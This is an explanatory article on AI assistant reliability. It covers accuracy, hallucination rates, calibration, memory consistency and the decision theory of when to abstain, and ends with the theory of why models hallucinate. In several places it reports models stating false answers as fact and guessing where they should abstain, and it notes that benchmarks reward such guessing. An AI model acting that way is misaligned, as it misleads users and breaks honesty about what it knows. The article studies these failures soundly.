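# Which reliability properties matter most in AI assistants: accuracy, calibration, hallucination rate or memory consistency

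## What the four properties measure

An AI assistant is a computer program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. The best-known examples are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) report in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week. Every such assistant is built around a large language model, a statistical system that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and produces text in reply.

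Reliability is how far a user can depend on an assistant's output. Researchers have broken it into several properties, and the four they discuss most are accuracy, hallucination rate, calibration and memory consistency. An assistant can do well on one and badly on another, and a change that improves one can worsen another. Developers and buyers therefore have to decide which property should improve first, for which users and for which tasks.

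### The model and the product

The language model is one part of an assistant. The assistant's developer adds a system prompt (standing instructions that the user never sees), web search, tools such as a calculator or a link to a calendar, and often a store of notes about the user from earlier conversations. Engineers call these additions the scaffold or the harness. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) treats an assistant's behaviour as the combined result of the model, the scaffold and the setting, meaning the people who use it, their task and whoever oversees them.

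Vishwarupe and colleagues describe two hypothetical products for doctors, both built on the same model. One passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model and shows the first reply. The other has the model collect the patient's history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. A test of the model alone would give both products the same score. In an experiment with 180 transcripts from three leading models, they also found that the same instruction to help users check the output raised one model's score for such help to the maximum but had no measurable effect on another's. So a developer cannot estimate a product's score by adding a fixed amount to the model's score for good instructions.

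Wang and colleagues measured how much AI models' scores differ between the ordinary chat page and the API (application programming interface), which other software uses to reach a model. Between March and May 2026, they sent the same questions from nine standard tests to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini both ways, submitting each question five times. On average, the systems scored 3.4 percentage points lower on the chat page than through the API. GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 4.6 points lower, which is about the same as the gap between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 when both ran through the API.

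Some rankings also changed between the API and the chat page. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 92.4% to 87.3% through the API but trailed it 88.3% to 89.0% on the chat page. The order hardly changed on a test of factual knowledge, where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%. API scores seem good enough for telling a strong model from a weak one, but poor for ranking models with similar scores.

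The researchers could not say what caused the gap. It appeared even though they had switched off memory and chat history everywhere, and search and other tools in ChatGPT and Claude. Adding publicly circulating copies of the companies' system prompts to the API requests barely changed the accuracy gap. The researchers also could not confirm that the products and the API used exactly the same version of each model, so differences between versions may explain part of the gap.

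The product sometimes does better than the API. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of conversations that may feed a user's delusions, found that ChatGPT-4o pointed users towards help 40 times as often on the chat page as through the API. ChatGPT-5 did so more often through the API, but the difference was smaller.

For agents, which are assistants that carry out multi-step tasks, the scaffold can determine the result. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 63% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with the test's standard harness and 99.9% with a more powerful one. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) compared how different scaffolds rank the same models on the same tasks. On a scale where 1 means full agreement, the rankings' agreement was 0.85 on one test and 0.15 on another,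 though the lower figure has a wide margin of error.

Most published scores, however, come from tests of a model outside its product. OpenAI says in a note to its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that it ran its tests in a research environment or through the API, and that ChatGPT's output may differ slightly.

### Right, wrong or no answer

When a question has a single right answer, an assistant can get it right, get it wrong or abstain, for example by replying "I don't know when that shop closes on Sundays". OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes a test of short factual questions that sorts replies as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

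Accuracy is the share of all questions that the assistant gets right. If a traveller asks for the opening hours of ten museums and the assistant gets eight right, accuracy is 80%, whether it gave the wrong hours for the other two or said it didn't know. Coverage is the share of questions that the assistant attempts. If it answers 15 of a pupil's 20 homework questions and says "I can't tell" for the other five, coverage is 75%.

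A hallucination is a plausible false statement that an assistant presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. On three tries it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn.

A wrong answer is not always a hallucination. "Possibly June, but please check" may be wrong, but it is not presented as fact. An automatic grader can also reject a correct answer because its list of accepted wordings is too short, a problem that Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) raise in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* Short-answer tests mostly count wrong answers as hallucinations anyway, which is workable as long as the reader knows what the count is divided by.

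Suppose two hypothetical assistants are each asked 100 questions. Assistant A gets 70 right and 28 wrong and abstains on 2, while Assistant B gets 60 right and 10 wrong and abstains on 30. A is more accurate, at 70% to B's 60%. A also hallucinates more, but how much more depends on the denominator. The table compares A and B with two real models whose SimpleQA results appear in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper by Kalai and colleagues. The real models' percentages in the last two rows are calculated from OpenAI's figures in the same way.

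| | Assistant A | Assistant B | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (accuracy) | 70% | 60% | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 28% | 10% | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 2% | 30% | 1% | 52% |
| Coverage | 98% | 70% | 99% | 48% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 28% | 10% | 75% | 26% |
| Wrong, as a share of attempted questions | 28.6% | 14.3% | 75.8% | 54.2% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 93% | 25% | 98.7% | 33.3% |

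Dividing wrong answers by all questions, as OpenAI does here, gives the number of false answers a user can expect from 100 questions. Dividing by attempted questions shows how far the user can trust an answer they have already received. Terven and colleagues use this second version and call it selective risk. gpt-5-thinking-mini looks worse on this measure. It gave about a third as many wrong answers as o4-mini, but more than half of the answers it gave were wrong.

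Dividing by the questions that an assistant failed to answer correctly isolates what happens when it lacks the answer: does it guess, or own up? Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define their hallucination rate this way for a test of 6,000 specialist questions, which models answer without search or other tools. (They grade some answers as partly correct, and these go into the denominator too.)

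That last measure is easy to misread because it excludes the questions an assistant gets right. An assistant with 95 right answers, 5 wrong ones and no abstentions would have a hallucination rate of 100%. Jackson and colleagues found that GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. The 81% applies to the 61% of questions that it did not get fully right, so it gave false answers to about 49% of the whole test. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26%, but it got only 16% of the questions right.

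Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test, lists Claude Fable 5.2 as the most accurate model on a newer version, at 79%, and a version of Gemini 4 as the model with the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. A buyer's choice of model will therefore depend on which of the two measures they use.

### Why published hallucination rates do not compare

Reported hallucination rates for the same model can differ widely between tests. OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra a rate of 4.2% on an internal test, against 12.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives 51% for Astra and 92% for Sol. Both sources rank Astra ahead of Sol, but their percentages can't be compared with each other because the questions differ and OpenAI does not state in its announcement what its percentages are percentages of.

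OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanied the release, uses another measure, the share of responses that contain any factual error. A long reply with forty true statements and one false one counts as a failure, just as a one-line falsehood does, so the rate will tend to rise with the length of the reply. The test uses conversations that users had already flagged for errors, and OpenAI warns against reading the result as the rate in everyday use.

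Even a single company's reported figure can change. Forlini compared archived copies of the Astra announcement and found that the hallucination rate it reported went from 4.2% to 2% on launch day and back to 4.2% by the next evening. OpenAI told her that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact model version, the scaffold and the run. That may be reasonable, but two points is about half of 4.2%. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told her that the system card did not even give the number of test items.

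A hallucination rate is almost impossible to interpret without its denominator, question set and scaffold. It may still help compare two models that the same people tested in the same way.

### Confidence

Calibration is how closely an assistant's confidence matches its success rate. Many assistants can state their confidence in an answer, in words or as a number, and researchers can also compute a confidence score from the model's internal probabilities. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 80% of the days for which she gave an 80% chance. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies the same standard to assistants, which should succeed 80% of the time when their confidence is 80%.

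Discrimination is the ability of a confidence score to rank right answers above wrong ones. Someone who has a letter translated, with a score on each sentence, can check the low-scoring sentences first, which helps if the mistakes are there. One common measure is how often a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% is no better than chance.

Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse, but an assistant can have either without the other. Assistant A was right in 70 of its 98 answers. If it labelled every answer "71% sure", its calibration would be almost perfect, but the labels would not help the user find the 28 mistakes. If it instead labelled every right answer 99% and every wrong one 95%, it would rank every right answer above every wrong one, but the numbers would be badly misleading. A developer could correct them by rescaling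 the scores, as Terven and colleagues do using a small set of questions with known answers. Rescaling cannot put uninformative scores into the right order, so poor discrimination is harder to fix.

Calibration also has a looser meaning. Jackson and colleagues call a model well calibrated when it abstains instead of guessing, although their test collects no confidence scores. A model could abstain sensibly and still assign inaccurate probabilities to the answers it does give.

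### Errors about the world, a document and the user

Suppose a tenant uploads her lease and asks how much notice she must give. The assistant may misstate the law. It may get the law right but misread the lease, telling her three months when the lease requires two. Or it may get both right but advise her as if she were the landlord, though she told it last week that she rents.

Researchers usually call a conflict with the world a factuality error, and a conflict with the supplied text or instructions a faithfulness error. They also use an overlapping pair of terms, extrinsic and intrinsic. Kalai and colleagues give an example of an intrinsic error. In ten separate trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", even though the word was in the prompt. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the overlapping vocabularies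 as a sign that the field has yet to settle its categories. Some researchers would reserve the word hallucination for departures from the evidence that a model was supposed to use, and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses this definition for its own tests. The broader sense, which covers both kinds of error, is closer to how most people use the word.

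The distinction matters because a reader can catch a misread lease with the lease alone, but needs an outside source to catch a false statement of law. A faithfulness test would also score a faithful summary of an inaccurate document as a success, even though the summary passes on a falsehood. Anthropic tests factual hallucinations and "input hallucinations" separately, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the technical document for its model Claude Mythos Preview.

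Errors about the user fall under memory consistency, which means keeping, updating, deleting and using what a user has said across sessions without loss, contradiction or invention. Suppose a man tells his assistant in March that he is vegetarian and in June that he has started to eat fish. If it still suggests only vegetarian meals in July, it has failed to update. If it warns him about a nut allergy he never mentioned, it has hallucinated a fact about him. Both errors have to be checked against the record of what he said or his own knowledge, because a general reference work doesn't contain this information.

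Ordinary accuracy tests do not measure memory consistency. Vishwarupe and colleagues had two trained coders examine ten well-known tests of assistants and one test of automatic judges. The coders scored whether each test covered memory of earlier turns in a conversation separately from whether it covered fitting replies to the user. Several tests covered memory of earlier turns, but only one, CURATe, measured fit to the user. It checks whether an assistant still takes account of safety-critical facts, such as an allergy, later in the conversation. Memory that lasts for months brings further requirements. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds two for systems that retain memory: whether they can recover from a fault, and whether people can govern them.

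### The same task twice

Repeatability is not one of the usual four properties, but researchers now measure it separately. An assistant is repeatable if it gives equally good results when the same task is run again or is worded differently. In an example from Rabanser and colleagues, a customer who types "cancel my subscription" should get the same result as one who types "end my plan".

Accuracy doesn't show this property because it is an average. Imagine two assistants that each succeed on 80% of office tasks. One always fails on the same fifth, say those that involve spreadsheets, and its users soon learn to do those themselves. The other has a one-in-five chance of failing on any task, so its users have to check everything.

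Repeating a question is also a poor test of truth. An assistant that gives the same false birthday on every try is repeatable in its wording but wrong each time, which is why the definition requires an equally good result and why agreement between answers can't replace checking them. A model with high accuracy can still give unrepeatable results, even on easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote questions that people find simple. The five best models got 96% to 98% of them right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to be right on every repeat and every close variant of a question.

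## What the cost of errors implies

Assistant A is right more often than Assistant B, but B gives fewer false answers. Which one a user should prefer depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with no answer. The engineer C. K. Chow studied the same problem in machines that read printed characters and could reject those they could not identify with enough certainty. His paper *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) derives the best rule for rejecting cases and relates the error rate to the rejection rate.

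Under Chow's rule, a classifier should reject a case when the expected cost of the best guess exceeds the cost of rejecting it (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, 2021). Researchers after Chow developed the idea under the name selective classification. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) pairs a classifier that produces an answer with a selection function that decides whether to release it. The same analysis applies to an assistant that can reply "I don't know".

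### When an answer is worth giving

Let a right answer be worth 1 point, a wrong answer cost k points and an abstention cost a points. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it yields on average

p − (1 − p)k = p(1 + k) − k.

Abstaining yields −a. Answering is therefore better when p(1 + k) − k is greater than −a, which rearranges to

p > (k − a) / (1 + k).

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold. If abstaining loses nothing and a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, the threshold is 50%. *TIAR* (2026), a paper on training models to abstain, gives the same figure for a scheme that scores right answers +1, wrong answers −1 and abstentions 0. The threshold rises to 80% when k is 4, 90% when k is 9 and 99% when k is 99.

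The value of a depends on what happens after the assistant declines. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) similarly interprets its abstention threshold as the usefulness of the fallback. If a colleague at the next desk knows the answer, a is close to zero. If the user has nobody else to ask, a may be large. When a is as large as k, the threshold falls to zero and the assistant should always answer. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of the field, rules out this case by assuming that a rejection is worse than a right answer but better than a wrong one.

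Chow's version assigns a loss of 0 to a right answer, 1 to a wrong one and c to a rejection, so the system should answer when p is above 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the threshold is 80%. Setting c = (1 + a)/(1 + k) turns one formula into the other.

Chow also found that rejection brings diminishing returns. According to *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015), he showed that the slope of the curve of errors against rejections equals the rejection threshold. Suppose a developer gradually raises an assistant's confidence threshold. Around 50%, withholding two more answers removes one wrong answer and one right one. Around 95%, withholding 20 more answers removes one wrong answer and 19 right ones.

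### Ranking A and B

On 100 questions, A scores 70 − 28k − 2a and B scores 60 − 10k − 30a. A has the higher score when

k < (10 + 28a) / 18.

If abstaining does no harm, A is better only when k is below 0.56, meaning a wrong answer does less than 0.56 times as much harm as a right answer does good. If an abstention does 0.25 times as much harm as a right answer does good, the threshold rises to 0.94.

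Both lines follow from comparing A's answers with B's. A gives 28 more answers than B, 10 more right and 18 more wrong, so in effect its extra answers are right 36% of the time. They are worth having only when the confidence threshold is below 36%.

If abstentions carry no penalty, an assistant that never answers scores zero. A falls below zero once k passes 2.5, and B once k passes 6. A buyer should then choose A if k is under 0.56, B if it is between 0.56 and 6, and neither if it is higher. In Terven and colleagues' formula for this case, the average score, after a change of scale, equals coverage × (1 − selective risk − threshold). An assistant therefore scores above zero only if the share of its attempted answers that are right is above the threshold, and that share is 71% for A and 86% for B.

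The two OpenAI models from the earlier table are further apart. For every 100 SimpleQA questions, o4-mini got two more right than gpt-5-thinking-mini and 49 more wrong. If abstaining carries no penalty, o4-mini scores higher only when k is below 0.04. But once k passes 0.85, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores worse than it would by abstaining on every question, because more than half of its attempted answers are wrong.

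Neither accuracy nor hallucination rate can settle these comparisons, because each relies on an assumption about the harm of errors that holds for few users. Ranking assistants by accuracy is right if a wrong answer is as bad as an abstention. If correct answers have no value, the right measure is wrong answers as a share of all questions, and the best assistant is one that never replies.

### What accuracy, discrimination and calibration contribute

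Accuracy limits how many questions an assistant can answer while meeting a given standard. Suppose a buyer wants 95% of the released answers to be right. A has only 70 right answers to release, so even a perfect filter could let through at most 73 of its 100 replies. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses this limit as a first test of feasibility. If a system is right on a fraction p of cases and answers a fraction c of them, the share of its answers that are right cannot exceed p/c. Of eight small language models tested on patients with ultra-rare diseases, the best put the correct diagnosis first in 4.6% of cases. Even if it answered only the most promising tenth of the cases, at most 46% of its answers could be right. A clinic that needed 50% would need a more accurate model, because a better confidence score could not raise that limit. Three larger configurations,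 with accuracies of 16% to 22%, passed the test.

Discrimination, meaning how reliably a confidence score ranks right answers above wrong ones, determines which answers an assistant withholds. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong 25% of the time and measured how many right answers it would have to discard to cut the error rate among its remaining answers to 5%. When the score ranked a random right answer above a random wrong one 71% of the time, the model had to discard 52% of its right answers. At 85%, it discarded about 28%. The loss became negligible only at 95% or higher, but the published methods they reviewed mostly fall between 70% and 85% on realistic factual questions. If the simulation is a fair guide, assistants will have to withhold many right answers to reach very low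 hallucination rates until discrimination improves.

Calibration matters because the threshold for answering is a probability. Suppose k is 9 and abstaining loses no points, so the assistant should answer only when its confidence is above 90%. If its "90%" answers are right only 70% of the time, each one loses 2 points on average. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best balance of errors and rejections when the probabilities contain errors. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) adds that exact probabilities are never available in practice.

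Good calibration alone does not let a threshold filter out errors. If A labels every answer "71% sure", as in the earlier example, a threshold of 70% releases all 98 answers and a threshold of 75% releases none. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) traces the distinction between calibration and discrimination to work by DeGroot and Fienberg in 1983 and Murphy in 1973. Murphy split the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, into three parts. One measures calibration, one measures how well the forecasts separate likely from unlikely cases, and one depends only on the overall success rate. A constant forecast that matches the overall success rate scores perfectly on calibration but gets no credit for separation.

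An experiment in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) comes close to this extreme. It compared ways of deciding which of about 10,700 answers from a small language model to release without human review. Roughly 80% of the answers were right. The model's stated confidence was fairly well calibrated, with an average error of 0.07, but took only eight different values. A cut-off of 0.5 released almost all the answers, and 82% of those released were right. A separate score that the researchers trained on the model's internal state was worse calibrated, with an average error of 0.22, but at the same cut-off it kept 76% of the right answers, and 95% of the answers it released were right. The Brier scores were nearly equal, at 0.15 and 0.16, so a buyer who looked only at that combined figure would have missed the difference.

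Rescaling the scores can repair calibration but does little for selection. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, show that rescaling the scores without changing their order releases exactly the same answers at any given coverage. In their tests on image classifiers, a common rescaling method improved calibration but hardly improved selection. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks improved selection most, because it changed the order of the scores.

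The repair may not carry over to other questions. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that calibration is a property of a score on a particular dataset. Terven and colleagues trained and calibrated an answer filter on one set of trivia questions. With a threshold of 65%, about 84% of the answers it released were right on new questions from that set, but only 54% were right on a second set, NQ-Open, where giving no answers would have scored better. Their automatic grader had rejected some valid answers, but correcting a sample by hand did not show that the filter did better than giving no answers.

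### Users who can check

In the model so far, users act on whatever they receive. *PA-User* (2026) simulates people reading AI-generated content who can accept it, spend effort verifying it, or discard it. The stakes also vary, from 0.95 for medicine and 0.85 for finance to 0.20 for simple explanations.

Suppose checking an answer takes v points off the user's score and always reveals whether the answer is right. A user who finds an error drops the answer and gets the score for an abstention, minus the v points. Checking is better than trusting the answer when (1 − p)(k − a) is more than v, and better than ignoring it when p(1 + a) is more than v. With k = 9, a = 0 and v = 0.1, the user should ignore answers with less than a 10% chance of being right, check those between 10% and about 99%, and trust the rest. Without the option to check, the user should ignore every answer below 90%.

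Accuracy therefore matters more when answers are easy to check. If users check every answer and abstentions carry no penalty, A scores 70 − 98v and B scores 60 − 70v, where v is the effort of one check. A is better whenever v is below about 0.36, however harmful an unchecked error would be. Programmers who can run code to see whether it works are often in this position, but a patient reading about an unfamiliar drug usually isn't.

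Users differ in how much they check AI output. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States. Of those who answered a question about checking, about 75% said they checked AI output at least some of the time. This figure is self-reported, and people who check only some of the time may still leave most answers unchecked.

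Real checks miss some errors too. A check that catches only a share q of them is worth making when q(1 − p)(k − a) exceeds v. For someone who has a contract translated into a language she can't read, q is near zero, so rereading the translation wastes her time. She has to rely on the assistant or pay someone else.

Greater accuracy can also let more errors through, because it can make checking no longer worthwhile. Take k = 9, a = 0 and v = 0.5. At 94% accuracy, a check saves 0.54 points on average, which is more than the 0.5 it uses, so a sensible user checks every answer and no errors get through. At 95%, a check saves only 0.45 points, so she stops checking, and five in every 100 answers are errors that get through. She still comes out slightly ahead because she no longer spends points on checks, but anyone else harmed by her errors is worse off.

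*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses this conflict for a worker and an employer. The worker decides whether to delegate a task to an AI system and how much effort to spend checking the result, while the employer cares mainly about the outcome. In the model, a tiny difference in checking ability can change the worker's best choice from doing the task by hand to delegating it, or from delegating and checking the result to delegating without checking. A better AI system can lower the quality of some workers' output because they check less. The model assumes fully rational workers, so this result does not depend on laziness or misplaced trust.

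Checking may also become relatively more expensive. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of automating a task is falling faster than the cost of verifying the result, and that some tasks will not be worth checking even where checking is technically possible. For those tasks, users will depend on the assistant's ability to withhold bad answers.

### Rare and severe errors

So far, every wrong answer has counted equally. One hypothetical assistant makes 50 errors in 1,000 answers, each causing a loss of 1 point. Another makes 10 errors in 1,000 answers, of which nine cause a loss of 1 point and one causes a loss of 200. The second assistant has a fifth of the hallucination rate but causes about four times the loss, 209 points against 50.

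An average over all questions can hide such errors, and a small test may not include any. If a severe error occurs once in 1,000 answers, a 100-question test has about a 90% chance of finding none. An average can also hide a weakness that testers could have found. The small models that Jiang and colleagues tested were right about 40% of the time on less rare diseases and at most 5% on ultra-rare ones, so a combined average would have misled a doctor with an ultra-rare case. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* calls for benchmarks that report the worst cases and the severity of failures instead of averages.

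One remedy is to use a different k, and so a different threshold, for each kind of question. This works only if the assistant can recognise dangerous questions. Some researchers prefer to set a separate limit on severe failures, so that many small successes can't offset them. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which models how often people should inspect an agent's work, suggests exploring mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, regardless of the system's estimated accuracy.

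### Errors that stay in memory

Unlike a wrong answer, which does its damage once, a wrong memory may affect many later answers. If an assistant doesn't update its memory when a vegetarian user says they now eat fish, every later restaurant suggestion may be wrong.

Suppose that each time the assistant uses the false memory, there is a chance r that the user notices and corrects it. The expected number of uses, N, is one plus, with probability 1 − r, the same number again:

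N = 1 + (1 − r)N, so N = 1/r.

If a stored error does harm k each time the assistant uses it, and has a chance r of being corrected after each use, it does k/r harm on average. With a one-in-ten chance of correction, that is ten times the harm of a single wrong answer. The chance is fairly high for restaurant suggestions, because the user sees them. It would be much lower if the assistant had stored the wrong profession and left out job advertisements without telling the user.

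The assistant also reuses correct memories, so it still has reason to store facts, but it has reason to check a fact once, when it stores it. Suppose a stored fact is 95% likely to be right, each use of a false fact loses 1 point, and asking the user to confirm it loses 0.2. For a single use, asking prevents an expected loss of only 0.05 points, so it isn't worthwhile. If a false fact would be used ten times before being corrected, the expected loss prevented rises to 0.5 points, which is more than the 0.2 lost by asking.

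Memory can also deteriorate when an assistant keeps rewriting it. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) models a chain of steps in which each step inherits the previous step's output. If each step introduces a new error with probability g and repairs an inherited one with probability ρ, the share of wrong outputs settles at g/(g + ρ − gρ). If this formula holds for a stored profile that the assistant rewrites after every session, a 2% error rate and a 10% repair rate would eventually leave the profile wrong about 17% of the time, though a test of single answers would show only the 2% error rate. Raising the repair rate to 50% would reduce the 17% to about 4%.

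### Four cases

The costs in the table below are illustrative. In each row, a right answer in that situation is assumed to be worth 1 point, and A and B are assumed to keep their earlier success rates. The scores are totals for 100 questions.

| Case | Cost of a wrong answer (k) | Cost of no answer (a) | Threshold | A | B | Never answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia question | 0.5 | 0.25 | 17% | 55.5 | 47.5 | −25 |
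| Drug dose, pharmacist available | 100 | 1 | 98% | −2,732 | −970 | −100 |
| Drug dose, no other help | 100 | 20 | 79% | −2,770 | −1,540 | −2,000 |
| Legal citation, unchecked | 50 | 0.5 | 97% | −1,331 | −455 | −50 |
| Legal citation, always checked at a price of 0.1 | none reach the court | 0.5 | 7% | 45.2 | 33 | −50 |
| Refund, company's costs | 4 | 0.5 | 70% | −43 | 5 | −50 |
| Refund, customer's costs | 10 | 0.2 | 89% | −210.4 | −46 | −20 |

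For a trivia question between friends, a wrong answer does little harm and "I don't know" is slightly disappointing. A is better here, and a guess with a one-in-five chance of being right is worth making.

A parent who asks for a child's dose of a medicine needs a much higher standard. If she can call a pharmacist, both assistants do more harm than good, and the best reply is to tell her to call. If she has no other help and the child needs the medicine, not answering is also dangerous. The threshold then drops to 79%, and B becomes better than no assistant, though its score is still very poor. A safety policy that counted only wrong answers would treat the two situations the same way.

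For a lawyer looking for a precedent, which tool is better depends on whether the lawyer checks the citations. Citing a case that doesn't exist can do serious harm in court, but looking up a case takes a minute. If the lawyer always looks them up, A is better because it finds more real cases. Reading the judgment to see whether it supports the argument takes longer, so 0.1 is a low figure for a full check. Professionals also do not always check. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* mentions a report Deloitte prepared for the Australian government with nonexistent references and an invented court quotation.

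In the refund case, the airline and its customers face different costs. An airline that would otherwise pay staff to answer every question does best with B. Its customers would rather wait for a person, because someone who buys a ticket because of a wrong answer may lose far more than the airline saves. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* also cites, the airline's chatbot had given a customer inaccurate information about bereavement fares. If an airline considers only its own costs, it will set the threshold too low for its customers.

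The most valuable improvement also depends on these costs. Turning an abstention into a right answer gains 1 + a points, and turning a wrong answer into an abstention gains k − a. For trivia, the gains are 1.25 and 0.25 points, so the developer should work on the assistant's knowledge. For the parent with a pharmacist on the phone, they are 2 and 99, so the developer should work on finding and withholding wrong answers. If B withheld its ten wrong answers and kept its 60 right ones, its score in that row would rise from −970 to +20.

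### When nobody knows the costs

Nobody can say exactly how the harm of a wrong dose compares with the benefit of a right one. Franc and colleagues note that the cost of a rejection is hard to set when it is measured in different units from the cost of an error, such as staff hours and injuries. The costs also vary between users, and a general-purpose assistant often can't tell who is asking, because a quiz player and a worried parent may type the same question about paracetamol.

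Rough estimates are often enough, however. If abstentions carry no penalty, a buyer choosing between A and B only needs to know whether k is below 0.56, between 0.56 and 6, or above 6. A buyer who is sure that a wrong answer does at least as much harm as a right answer does good can rule out A, unless users check its answers.

Instead of assigning costs to errors, a developer can set a target. Franc and colleagues consider two: answer as many cases as possible while keeping the error rate among the answers below a limit, or make as few errors as possible while answering a required share of cases. They prove that both targets, like Chow's costs, lead to ranking cases by expected error and answering only those below a cut-off. A target therefore still implies a cost for errors, even if the developer didn't intend one. For example, if abstaining scores zero, answering only when confidence is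 at least 80% implies that a wrong answer is four times as bad as a right one is good. Developers can work out this implied cost to check whether a target is sensible.

Another reply to the objection is to state the threshold openly. Terven and colleagues gave a model questions with a required confidence of 65% or 85%, and Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state their penalties in the same way. Telling a model the threshold may not be enough, since *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes models that don't follow the thresholds they are given. A company that builds a pharmacy service or a quiz game can instead apply its own threshold outside the model, with a filter like the one Terven and colleagues trained, and change that threshold without retraining the model.

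Yona and colleagues propose that the assistant give its answer and say how uncertain it is, so that it can serve users for whom errors have different consequences. The quiz player can then use an answer marked "about 60% likely", and the parent can ring the pharmacist instead. The person an error would harm decides how much uncertainty to accept. But this only works if the stated uncertainty distinguishes good answers from bad ones and the user heeds it.

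## Why guessing persists in theory

When a wrong answer is worse than an abstention, an assistant should decline every question on which its confidence is below the threshold. Yet o4-mini attempted 99% of the SimpleQA questions and got 75% of them wrong. Kalai and colleagues explain such guessing by looking at the two stages of building an assistant. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a very large body of text, and the result is called a base model. They prove that well-trained base models will produce some falsehoods even if all their training text was true. In post-training, the developer turns the base model into an assistant, partly by rewarding good replies. They argue that the usual tests encourage guessing by giving an assistant a better score for it than for admitting ignorance.

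### Facts that follow no pattern

The proof extends a result from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) about arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from a rule. One example in the paper is a sentence about who ate a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday. A model can repeat such a fact if it appeared in the training data. Otherwise, the model has no basis for rating a true sentence about the lunch as more plausible than a false one.

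A method that goes back to Alan Turing can estimate how often a model will be in this position. The share of items in a sample that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species on her list, the next bird she sees has about a one in five chance of belonging to a species she hasn't recorded. Kalai and Vempala proved that a base model's hallucination rate on arbitrary facts is, with high probability, at least the share of facts that appear once in training, minus the model's miscalibration and some small corrections.

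The result covers fewer errors than the paper's title suggests. It does not cover arithmetic errors, because sums follow rules that a model can learn. Kalai and Vempala also find no statistical reason for a model to invent references, because most published articles appear in many places, such as indexes and their authors' web pages. Invented references, which were among the best-known hallucinations when the paper was written, must therefore have other causes. For example, the model may be too small to store every title.

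### From judging text to writing it

Kalai and colleagues generalise this result by comparing two tasks, writing valid text and judging whether a given text is valid. Writing is at least as hard as judging, because a model that reliably writes valid text must in effect have ruled out the invalid alternatives. Any base model can also be used to judge validity, since it assigns a probability to every text, and texts above a chosen probability can be counted as valid.

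Their judging test is half valid text and half errors picked at random. The bound is

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

The error rate is the share of the base model's output that is wrong. V is the set of valid texts, E is the set of plausible but wrong ones, and |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in each set. The misclassification rate is the share of test items the model misclassifies when it accepts as valid every text it gives a probability above 1/|E|. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the share of the model's output that falls among the accepted texts and the share of real text that does.

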